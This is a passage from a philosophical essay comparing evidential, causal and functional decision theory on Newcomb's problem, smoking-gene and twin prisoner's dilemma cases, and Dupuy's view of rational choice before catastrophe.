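Dupuy defends one-boxing with a claim about what the predictor would have done had the agent chosen otherwise. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends one-boxing, but without any such claim. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). On his view, as *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* explains, people should choose the act with the highest news value, roughly the act they would be happiest to learn they were going to perform. Defenders of causal decision theory, or causalists, look for the act with good effects instead. Weirich (2015), reviewing *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT, contrasts the two aims as choosing an auspicious option and choosing an efficacious one.

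The value of an act A is:

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × V(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S of the world. Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given A, which is her credence that A and S are both true divided by her credence that A is true.

Usually the act provides no evidence about the state, and then the formula gives ordinary advice. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed imagines having to bet a dollar on one of two racehorses. A winning bet on Dunaden is worth 10 to him, a winning bet on Red Cadeaux is worth 8, and a losing bet is worth nothing. He is 25 per cent confident that Dunaden will win and 75 per cent confident that Red Cadeaux will. His choice of bet gives him no evidence about which horse will win, so the bets are worth 2.5 and 6, and he backs Red Cadeaux, as a causalist would.

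In Newcomb's problem the agent's choice is evidence about whether the million is in the box, so her conditional expectation is higher for taking one box. The calculation uses only the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both. Causalists accept both figures. We can likewise accept that if Ann took her umbrella this morning, the forecast was for rain, without ranking possible worlds. Difficulties arise only over what the forecast would have been if she had taken it, and the evidentialist does not need to answer that kind of question.

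In a passage that Price and Liu quote, the British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that, before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability of "If I take both boxes, I shall get only $1,000". Afterwards, the rules of English might entitle him to say that he would have got more by taking both, but he regarded that as a remark about how people use such sentences.

### Ahmed against the dominance argument

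An evidentialist who takes one box still knows that the two boxes together hold $1,000 more. Ahmed tries to show that this gives causalists little ground for objecting, because their own theory also leads them to pass up guaranteed money. His example is a game called Newcomb Insurance, which the essay *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes and criticises.

The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before anyone opens the box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75. Betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

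| | He forecast one box | He forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When she bets, she is almost certain that the predictor was right, so she will bet on "right" whether she is a causalist or an evidentialist. A causalist therefore ends up in the first row or the third. But whatever the predictor forecast, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. She has made a pair of choices knowing that another pair would have paid more. Ahmed concludes that she has no grounds to criticise one-boxers for doing the same with a single choice.

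The essay takes the causalist side and replies that an agent controls only the choice in front of her and should treat the bet she will make later like another person's act. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would be better off if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone, and neither has made a mistake.

That is a fair defence of the causalist's conduct in the game. But it means that the slogan "you could have had more whatever he forecast" is no longer an argument by itself. It is relevant only when the better option was under the agent's control, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what an agent controls.

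Another of Ahmed's cases concerns the fixity of the past. An agent who is certain that the world is deterministic must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. If the proposition is true, the first bet wins $10 and the second wins $1. If it is false, the first loses $1 and the second loses $10. The first bet is $9 better either way, and she cannot cause the past to have been different, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But she will lose $1 if she takes the first bet, because the proposition will then be false, and win $1 if she takes the second, because it will then be true.

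An evidentialist takes the second bet and wins. A causalist who follows Lewis has to say that if she had taken it, a small miracle would have occurred and she would have lost $10. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends causal decision theory against a dilemma of this kind from Ahmed and Adam Elga, and points out that the laws of nature act as predictors. They resemble Dupuy's essential predictor more closely than any human forecaster could.

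### A gene for smoking

The usual objection to EDT is that it leads people to choose acts that are evidence of good outcomes instead of acts that cause them. In the 1950s the British statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a genetic difference might dispose some people both to smoke and to fall ill. He was wrong, but philosophers still use his hypothesis as a test case for EDT.

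Suppose it is true, and that half of a group of 1,000 people carry the gene:

| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 carriers | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| 500 others | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 |

Smoking does not affect anyone's risk of cancer, which is sixty per cent for carriers and ten per cent for everyone else. Yet half of smokers get cancer, compared with a fifth of non-smokers, because smokers are more likely to be carriers.

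Suppose a member of this group assigns a value of −100 to getting cancer and 5 to the pleasure of smoking. If her conditional credences are those in the bottom row, she values smoking at 5 − 50 = −45 and abstaining at −20, so she gives up cigarettes. This looks like a mistake, because giving them up doesn't change whether she has the gene and only deprives her of a harmless pleasure. If EDT recommends one-boxing for the same bad reason, its recommendation is worth little.

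### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT answer that the agent should not use the bottom row, because she knows more about herself than that she belongs to the group. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to. Suppose that all 500 carriers feel a craving, that 125 non-carriers feel it too, and that four in five of those who feel it smoke, whether or not they carry the gene. These figures reproduce the table. Of the 625 people with the craving, 500, or 80 per cent, are carriers. The proportion is the same among those who smoke and those who don't, so both groups have a 50 per cent chance of cancer.

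An agent who notices the craving therefore already knows that her risk is higher. Smoking is now worth −45 to her and abstaining −50, so she smokes. The 20 per cent risk that made stopping look better was an average over 500 non-smokers, 375 of whom had never felt the craving. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after an imaginary tickle that would tell an agent which state she is in. The tickle *screens off* the act from the state, which means that once she knows about the tickle, the act gives her no further evidence about the state.

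Lewis pointed out that this defence is limited, because some people cannot tell how strong their desires are, and something other than beliefs and desires influences some choices. If everyone in the group craves cigarettes and the gene affects only who gives in, noticing the craving does not help people tell whether they carry the gene. The figures are then 50 and 20 per cent again, and the advice is again to abstain.

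Even then the evidentialist has a reply, suggested by a remark of Price and Liu. Someone who gives up smoking *in order to* lower her probability of cancer is as likely to have the gene as any other smoker. If all 1,000 people read about EDT and stopped for that reason, 350 of them, or 35 per cent, would get cancer. The same number would get cancer if they all smoked, so they would be worse off by exactly the value of the pleasure they gave up. The figure of 100 cases among 500 non-smokers comes from people who abstained for other reasons, so it is poor evidence about someone who abstains for this one. The reply fails only if the gene also affects who finds the argument persuasive, and such a gene would be much stranger than Fisher's.

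The defence may also undermine the evidentialist case for taking one box. If an agent's knowledge of her own inclinations screens off her choice in the smoking case, it might do so in Newcomb's problem as well, and then an evidentialist should take both boxes. Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells wanted this result. Eells assumed that whatever enables the predictor to forecast a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what they are (he called this knowledge a "metatickle"), her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents of the box.

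Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes. In his model, the agent leans towards whichever act currently has the higher value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the difference between the probability of the million given one choice and its probability given the other shrinks. If she is leaning towards one box, the two acts eventually become equally good, and she stops there, close to choosing one box but not fully decided. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, questions why a rational person should stop deliberating when two options are equally good if she could still learn more about herself. In his model she continues, the difference keeps shrinking, and she ends up taking both boxes.

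He does not claim that this always happens. If the agent believes that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she could not discover by reflection, the gap stays open and she may take one box. Huttegger thinks that such an agent cannot regard herself as acting purely on her reasons. Frank Ramsey went further and held that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person choosing, though it may be for an onlooker. On his view, no evidentialist would take one box.

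One-boxing evidentialists therefore need the tickle defence to work for the gene and fail for the predictor. The two cases might differ in this way because Fisher's gene gives people an inclination that they can follow or resist, while a good predictor forecasts the choice itself, including what the agent does after examining her inclinations. To test this, we could look at players who noticed the same leaning towards one box, and compare those who followed it with those who reconsidered and took both. If the first group still finds the million far more often, awareness of the leaning does not screen off the choice from the prediction, and EDT recommends one box. If both groups find it equally often, the predictor was only detecting the leaning, and an agent who is aware of hers should take both.

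### When a choice settles an earlier state

Dupuy and the two-boxer agree that the agent's choice does not cause the forecast. Price and Liu think both concede this too quickly. Their argument starts from a 1954 example in which Dummett imagines finding that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. Months of investigation turn up no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!" so that nobody would have sent him a bill the day before.

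In Dummett's example, a man says "Click!" before opening an envelope and then finds no bill in it. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence for each "Click!". The bill is either in the envelope or not, so he seems to do better by keeping his tuppence. Dummett called the link between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal" in 1954, but by 1964 he was writing of backward causation. Under the later description of the same example, a causalist has to recommend paying.

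To decide which description is right, she needs a test for causation. She might use one that has nothing to do with choice, such as that no cause comes later than its effect. But then she has to explain why a person who wants fewer bills should care about causes in that sense. Or she might count one thing as a cause of another when doing the first is an effective way of getting the second. In that case she cannot tell whether "Click!" is a cause until she knows whether paying for it makes sense, which she was relying on her theory to determine. Appealing to counterfactuals does not help, because whether the bill would still have been there if Dummett had kept quiet is disputed in the same way.

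Price and Liu compare the two-boxer to someone who misuses the idea of chance. Lewis thought that people should normally match their credences to the known chances, but not if, for example, a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin is about to land tails. It would then be silly to accept an even bet on heads. Ned Hall prefers to say that the chances in such a case are unusual, but he agrees with Lewis about the bet. As far as Price and Liu know, nobody bets on heads on the ground that the coin is fair. They find it odd that two-boxing, the corresponding position about causation, is orthodox and that Lewis himself held it.

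A causalist has two good answers. First, the person who bets on heads loses, whereas the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than her opaque box contained, whichever forecast the predictor made. Price and Liu would say that this assumes the contents are independent of her choice, which is the point in dispute, but the difference still makes the comparison unpersuasive to anyone who isn't already inclined to agree. Second, Dummett required that the pattern have no ordinary causal explanation. In Newcomb's problem it usually has one, since the predictor studied the agent and her character led to both the forecast and the choice. Price and Liu's argument is therefore strongest for "Click!" and weaker for a predictor who works by knowing people.

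Dupuy separates causal from counterfactual dependence and tells agents to act on counterfactual dependence where causal dependence is missing. This advice is hard to reconcile with the example of Ann, who carries an umbrella only when rain is forecast. The forecast depends counterfactually on her umbrella, but nobody would advise her to carry one in order to make the earlier forecast one of rain. If she carried it for that reason, she would break the habit that made the counterfactual true, and the forecast would be unchanged.

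Some counterfactual dependence is useless to an agent, so Dupuy has to distinguish the kind she can use. The obvious criterion is that the dependence persists when she acts on it. People who take one box in order to get the million find it there, whereas people who take umbrellas in order to change the forecast have no effect on it. Price and Liu would have causalists recognise a cause by this same test of whether acting is an effective strategy. If Dupuy accepts the test, the agent's power over the box differs from ordinary causation only in that its effect comes before the act rather than after it. He could accept this consequence, as Dummett did in 1954, but he could no longer present one-boxing as a form of rationality that causal reasoning cannot arrive at.

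Price's work on time travel is relevant to how far backward influence could extend. In 1996 he argued that travel into the past is wildly improbable, because endless unlikely accidents would have to stop travellers from killing their grandfathers. Price (2026) withdraws this argument in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, because the accidents are unlikely only if one already assumes that nobody travels in time. He still thinks that the drawbacks of accepting causal loops in a theory outweigh the benefits. He argues that a story can be consistent and still quite implausible, as with Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster.

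However, an influence on the past need not create a loop if no information about the earlier effect can reach the later cause, a loophole that Price credits to Dummett. Price does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box fits this description. If the agent could look inside before choosing, she could resolve to take both boxes when the million was there and only the opaque box when it was not, and no forecast would be correct. Because the box is closed, she cannot do this. In Dupuy's projected time, by contrast, people hear the forecast and react to it, and the loop he draws between past and future is the kind Price considers too problematic to accept.

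### Where Dupuy and the evidentialist part

The evidentialist and Dupuy both take one box when the predictor could not be wrong, but their arguments have different requirements. The evidentialist needs only that the agent's credence in the million be slightly higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so a friend who is right 60 per cent of the time is reliable enough to pass the threshold discussed earlier. How the friend predicts matters only where it bears on what the agent already knows about herself. Dupuy's argument requires that the forecast match the choice she makes and that it would have matched the other choice had she made that one instead.

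Evidential decision theory and Dupuy's reasoning lead to different choices when the predictor works by reading faces. Suppose the agent knows his method but has no idea how her own face strikes him. An evidentialist relies on his track record and takes one box. On Dupuy's reasoning, she should ask what he would have forecast if she had chosen differently. A face-reader would have made the same forecast, so the first step of Dupuy's argument is false of this predictor. Without that step, an agent who reasons as Dupuy does should take both boxes, as a causalist would.

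Dupuy could avoid this only by giving up what makes his position distinct. If counterfactual dependence is only statistical dependence, as Fourny and colleagues define it, the face-reader's forecast does depend on the choice, and Dupuy's agent takes one box after all. But then she is simply following EDT, and the argument no longer uses the claim about what would have happened.

The case of Mary and the baker's loaf shows the opposite disagreement. Once Peter has handed her the bread, an evidentialist Mary already knows that he trusted her, so she walks off without paying, no matter how well he judges customers. In the theory that Fourny and Reiche developed with Dupuy, she pays. That theory requires certainty that Peter would not trust her if she were going to steal the bread. If the evidentialist Mary were that certain, her credence that she would walk off would be zero, and she could not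 calculate the expected value of doing so, because her formula divides by that credence.

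## Functional decision theory and the predictor's model of the agent

Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked one-boxers why, if it is right to pass up the dominant option in Newcomb's problem, it is wrong to pass up a harmless pleasure on the grounds that it is a sign of a bad gene. Evidential decision theory treats the two cases alike unless the tickle defence separates them. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) looked for a difference that could be built into the theory itself.

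In his version of the gene case, a gene makes its carriers chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is the better choice for everyone, but someone whose friend starts chewing has reason to worry that the friend carries the gene.

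A causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes his forecast, but she would refuse to bind herself never to chew gum, because that would not change her genes. Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem therefore differ even by her standards. Yudkowsky's theory represents the agent's decision as the output of a computation, which other systems may also carry out, and recommends that she choose that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gave the idea its current name and form.

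People seldom meet anyone who can reliably predict their choices, but a computer program may face such predictors all the time. Its makers can copy it, read its code and test it on a trial problem before deciding what to entrust to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the makers base this decision on how they expect the program to behave, they have put it in a situation like Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, on programs that can rewrite themselves. If such a program follows causal decision theory, it will replace that theory for all future games with predictors but still take both boxes wherever the forecast has already been made, so its designers could not count on it to keep the theory they gave it.

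### Dependence through a shared calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their central idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the result of the sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's display and would have written something different if the display had been different. If two calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

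Applied to Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent decides by some procedure, which takes in her beliefs and aims and gives out an act.
2. Yesterday the predictor built a model of that procedure, perhaps a simulation or just a good mental picture, and worked out what it would give.
3. If the model is accurate, it and the procedure must agree, as two working calculators must.
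4. So in supposing that her procedure gives out "one box", the agent should also suppose that the model did, and that the predictor put the million in.
5. She compares the two possible outputs on that basis and chooses the better.

A diagram with arrows from causes to effects shows how functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory. The agent's disposition has one arrow to her act and another to the forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to the payoff. A causal decision theorist evaluates an act by setting its value directly. She cuts the arrow leading into the act and recalculates only its effect, the payoff, so the forecast stays the same. In the functional decision theorist's diagram, the output of her decision procedure replaces the disposition. She sets that output directly, and because it has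 arrows to both the act and the forecast, both change.

All three theories tell the agent to pick the act *a* with the highest expected value, E(V), and they differ in what she supposes when she calculates it:

- evidential: E(V | act = a)
- causal: E(V | do(act = a))
- functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The vertical bar means "given that", and "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the operation of setting something by hand. P is the agent's probabilities, G is her diagram of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure for those three inputs.

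With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of the million 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01. One box is then worth $990,000 and both boxes $11,000, the same figures that an evidentialist gets. The two theories disagree about the gum. The gene does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so no arrow runs from the output of her procedure to the gene. When she supposes that she chews, her probability of carrying the gene stays the same and her risk of dying goes down, so she chews. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore recommend taking one box and chewing gum by the same rule, without relying on the tickle defense. They also think the smoking version of the gene problem is badly confused and unfair to evidentialists, because if everyone in the population followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and smoking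 could not be correlated with the gene.

An agent who knows she follows functional decision theory will be 99 per cent sure that the million is there, but this gives her no reason to take both boxes. When she considers taking both, she cannot, under the theory, treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and add the $1,000. She has to suppose that her decision procedure outputs "both", and in that case the box is probably empty.

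### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same reasoning applies when the agent's counterpart is another player. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, unable to communicate. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

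The twin prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem. A causal decision theorist defects because she gets $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. A functional decision theorist asks what conclusion the reasoning she shares with her twin should reach. She gets $1,000 if it leads them to defect and $1,000,000 if it leads them to cooperate, so she cooperates, and her twin does too.

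The copy need not be perfect. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is the same, and cooperation is better whenever the other player's procedure has a greater than 0.5005 chance of giving the same output as hers. Yudkowsky presents his theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, but its condition is stricter. The players must face the same payoffs and also reason about them in the same way, because a causal decision theorist facing those payoffs defects.

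### Carlsmith and Soares on controlling the past

In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case that convinced him that causal decision theory is wrong. The agent is a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, put the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs, including a whiteboard and markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. If the program wants a certain sentence on the copy's whiteboard, it only has to write that sentence on its own, even if light could not cross the distance in time. Carlsmith concludes that people can "control" events they have no causal contact with, including past ones, and he finds this extremely weird.

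Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, sent him comments arguing that the weirdness comes from using "you" for only one of the two bodies. If the same procedure runs in two rooms, there is no further fact about which body is really the agent. Both bodies carry out the procedure's decision, and neither controls the other. Soares also distinguished a person's decision procedure from the whole person. Two people who recognise that they are playing the same simple game may make the same calculation and act alike, though they would never draw the same picture. Likewise, a predictor may be able to tell that someone will take one box without knowing what she would draw.

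Soares denies that he, with all his memories and quirks, controls anything in the past. But he holds that his decision procedure controls what comes after each place where it runs, and some of those places may be earlier than he is. He concludes that one controls nothing earlier than the first instance of one's decision procedure. Carlsmith replied that it would still feel like magic if his own procedure turned out to be running in a squid-person ten light years away, and he suspected that their remaining disagreement was partly about how to talk.

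He may be right about the word "control", but Soares's account limits how much of the past depends on the agent's choice. Dupuy's one-boxer had to accept that if she had chosen differently, there would have been no banknotes in the box at noon yesterday, and Dupuy did not explain why. On Soares's account, the banknotes are an ordinary effect of the output of the predictor's model, which had to match her choice because the model was computing the same thing she was. Nothing that happened before the predictor began to model her depends on her choice, including when the bank printed the notes.

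### The hitchhiker and the bomb

A functional decision theorist keeps to the best output of her decision procedure even when she can already see what the predictor has done. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift if she will pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. He will have no way to enforce the bargain there, but he can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once she is in the city, causal and evidential decision theory both tell her to keep her money. If she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and he will probably drive on. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a traveller who would keep the money can expect to lose $990,000, while one who would pay can expect to lose $10,990. Functional decision theory therefore tells her to pay. For the same reason, it tells an agent facing transparent boxes to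 leave the $1,000, even though she can see the $1,000,000 in the other box.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, devised a harsher case. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and whoever takes it will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right" and so had planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

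Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box. If her procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, and then there was no bomb and the box was free. An agent who always takes the right box pays $100 every time. Taking the left box is the better rule unless burning to death is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this recommendation shows that the theory is wrong, because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should take the act that brings her most.

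Defenders reply that the case is rarer than it appears, because people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. The post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* traces many such objections to neglect of the dependence between agent and predictor.

In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares answered a similar charge about the hitchhiker by dividing the problem into two cases. If the driver did not reason accurately about the traveller, everyone agrees that she should keep her money. If he did, she cannot both be in the city and refuse to pay, so a traveller who imagines refusing should imagine dying in the desert. Carlsmith wondered whether she could reply that she is in the city, and that refusing would show that the driver had misjudged her. Soares answered that she does not control whether the driver is accurate. He added that an agent who took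 one box when the boxes were closed but both when they were transparent would have a consistent theory, though she would pay in advance to stop following it.

This reply is less persuasive for the bomb. An agent who takes the left box to save $100 is relying on there being no bomb in it, and she can see one. That breaks Mackie's Knowledge Principle, which forbids pursuing an aim that requires something one knows to be false. A defender can say that she is only carrying out the best procedure, but the procedure was best because of what it would lead a predictor to do, and the prediction has already been made. She had an excellent reason before the simulation to be someone who takes the left box, but it is hard to see why she would still have that reason after reading the note.

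In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes much of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the German philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which followers of the theory live worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and decided by functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children. One reader objected that the story would contradict itself if every ancestor had faced this choice. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that the father and son were probably alike.

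Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. They grant that they have no exact definition of fairness. Schwarz doubts that they can define it without already favouring their theory, since a two-boxer will say that her payoff also depends on what is in the box. To build agents that cooperate with their twins, he suggests instead making them care about what happens to others. Such an agent can follow causal decision theory and cooperate, just as a customer who dislikes cheating pays the baker.

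### Predictors who do not model the agent

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at where people come from. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, the prediction is then merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. He reports Abram Demski's suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing here, but thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation.

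Taking the $1,000 seems better if the predictor knows only that the agent is English. Leaving the money would not change her nationality, and the predictor would have left the other box empty anyway. The same is true of a predictor who reads faces, so functional decision theory agrees there with Dupuy's reasoning rather than the evidentialist's.

MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in the predictor should not change the theory's advice. If the predictor were made gradually more sophisticated, from a gene to a mind, the theory would at some point switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. An agent's uncertainty about what kind of predictor she faces can weaken this objection. If r is her credence that the predictor modelled her procedure correctly, and she otherwise treats the contents as independent of her choice, the earlier calculation applies, and taking one box is better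 whenever r is above one in a thousand. As the predictor changes, r changes gradually. The recommended act still switches at some point, but this is true of any theory that compares expected values.

### If the procedure had given a different output

A harder objection is that functional decision theory requires reasoning from impossibilities. Every calculation in the theory supposes that the agent's decision procedure gives a particular output. But if the procedure outputs "one box" for a certain problem, it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from an impossibility *counterpossibles*, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

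A reader of Carlsmith's essay used the twins to illustrate the difficulty. Carlsmith rules out the outcome in which one program cooperates and the other defects because it is impossible, but if the program in fact defects, joint cooperation is impossible too.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks an account of which things depend on a procedure. Their formula takes the diagram G of these dependencies as given, and they know of no general method for discovering them from observation. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. An agent only needs to answer the narrower question of how a predictor's forecast would change, and people are fairly good at that.

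Schwarz objects that mathematicians who suppose something false accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box, so supposing that it recommended two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent who supposed this while remaining certain of arithmetic would also have incoherent probabilities. And if a procedure had given a different answer to one problem, nothing determines whether its answers to other problems would have stayed the same.

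A more recent blog essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes the same point about procedures that are similar but not identical, such as those of two brothers or two successive versions of an AI model. Nothing seems to determine how one would change if the other did. The obvious repair, asking how likely the second is to give a certain answer given that the first does, brings back evidential decision theory and its trouble with the gene.

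MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about when two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same in both countries, the two calculators compute different things. If it has the opposite meaning abroad, they do the same sums in different notation.

These objections are weaker in some cases than in others. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose merely that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible. This is enough for Carlsmith's twins, because the authorities might have copied a program that cooperates, and then both copies would have cooperated. The same reasoning covers a predictor who simulates the agent from a brain scan, because a different brain would have produced a different scan. The agent does not have to suppose that any arithmetic is false,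 but she must be willing to consider a past in which she was built differently. This approach helps only where copying or scanning connects the two systems. The theory still has no account of two civilisations that arrived at the same procedure independently, or of a predictor who reaches the right answer by a quite different method.

Functional decision theory has had little success among academic philosophers. The journal rejected the paper, although Schwarz had recommended allowing revisions, and according to the blog essay, no academic decision theorist accepts the theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes evidential and causal decision theory as the particularly influential schools.

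### Dupuy and the shared procedure

Dupuy and functional decision theorists both favor taking one box. They also agree that nothing the agent does causes the forecast, but that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent knows information can't travel back in time. Schwarz, crediting Terry Horgan, grants that when the predictor is highly reliable, English allows a backtracking reading on which a two-boxer would have found the million had she taken one box. But he thinks the non-backtracking reading is still available, and is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

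The forum post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* comes closer still to Dupuy. It starts from the idea that only one course of events is actual and that people construct the others to compare them. In a deterministic world, a story in which everything stays the same until the agent suddenly turns right instead of left is inconsistent, so it is natural to change the past as well. This change is a step in constructing the story, in which causes still come before their effects. Dupuy reaches a non-causal power over the past in nearly the same way, but he relies on an essential predictor where the post relies on determinism.

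The similarity is not evidence of influence. Dupuy published his argument in 1992 and 2000, well before Yudkowsky's paper, but Yudkowsky and Soares cite neither him nor Fourny, and the forum post mentions neither. Both traditions draw on Nozick, Lewis and Hofstadter, so they could easily have reached similar conclusions separately.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the dependence of the past on the future to a calculation that two systems share, so the dependence extends only as far as the effects of that calculation. If nobody has modelled an agent, the past is fixed in every sense that matters to her decision. Dupuy makes the dependence a feature of time. In projected time the past reacts to the future, and he does not limit the dependence as Soares does. He also treats the future as fixed. Functional decision theory does not require this, because its agent compares two outputs and expects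 a different future from each.

Suppose that in the two games between Peter and Mary, Peter foresees Mary's choice with 90 per cent accuracy by modelling her decision procedure. Paying for the loaf and resisting are already the better policies at accuracies well below this, so if Mary follows functional decision theory, she pays in the baker's shop and resists in the other game, even when she can see that Peter has gone on. In the theory that Fourny and Reiche developed with Dupuy, she also pays, but only because she is certain that Peter is infallible, and she yields in the other game.

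## Whether a catastrophe has a predictor

The three decision theories recommend the same act in most decisions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they agree whenever the agent's act causes everything that varies with it. They can disagree when another actor has predicted what she will do. In Newcomb's problem that actor is the man who filled the opaque box. To apply the case for one-boxing to a nuclear war or a flood, one has to say who predicted the choices people now face, and what the predictor did in response before they chose.

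In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy lists people who forecast tomorrow's traffic, election results, next year's inflation and future levels of greenhouse gases. He calls them prophets in a secular sense, because they and their audience know that people will themselves make the future they announce. But a forecaster plays the part of Newcomb's predictor only if he acted on his forecast in a way that affects what the chooser gets. A hydrologist who foresees that a town will not build its flood wall, and only writes this in his diary, does not meet this condition, because the diary entry does not affect what happens to the town.

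### The adversary, the atmosphere and the accident

Nuclear war is the catastrophe closest to Newcomb's problem because it involves an adversary. The adversary's planners ask how the other government would respond to an attack or a threat, and they choose weapons, plans and demands accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simpler adversary of this kind. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that publishes it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim would pay.

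Once the program is running, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, as the blackmailer predicted, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A functional decision theorist refuses, because if her decision procedure outputs "refuse", the blackmailer has almost certainly predicted this and not started the program. She refuses even after receiving the demand, when she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her, as long as such mistakes are rare enough. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better when e is below one in a thousand.

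The threshold error rate is the harm of giving in divided by the harm of the disaster. A government that thought nuclear war a million times worse than some concession would need an adversary who misjudged governments like it less than one time in a million. It is hard to believe that any intelligence service is that accurate.

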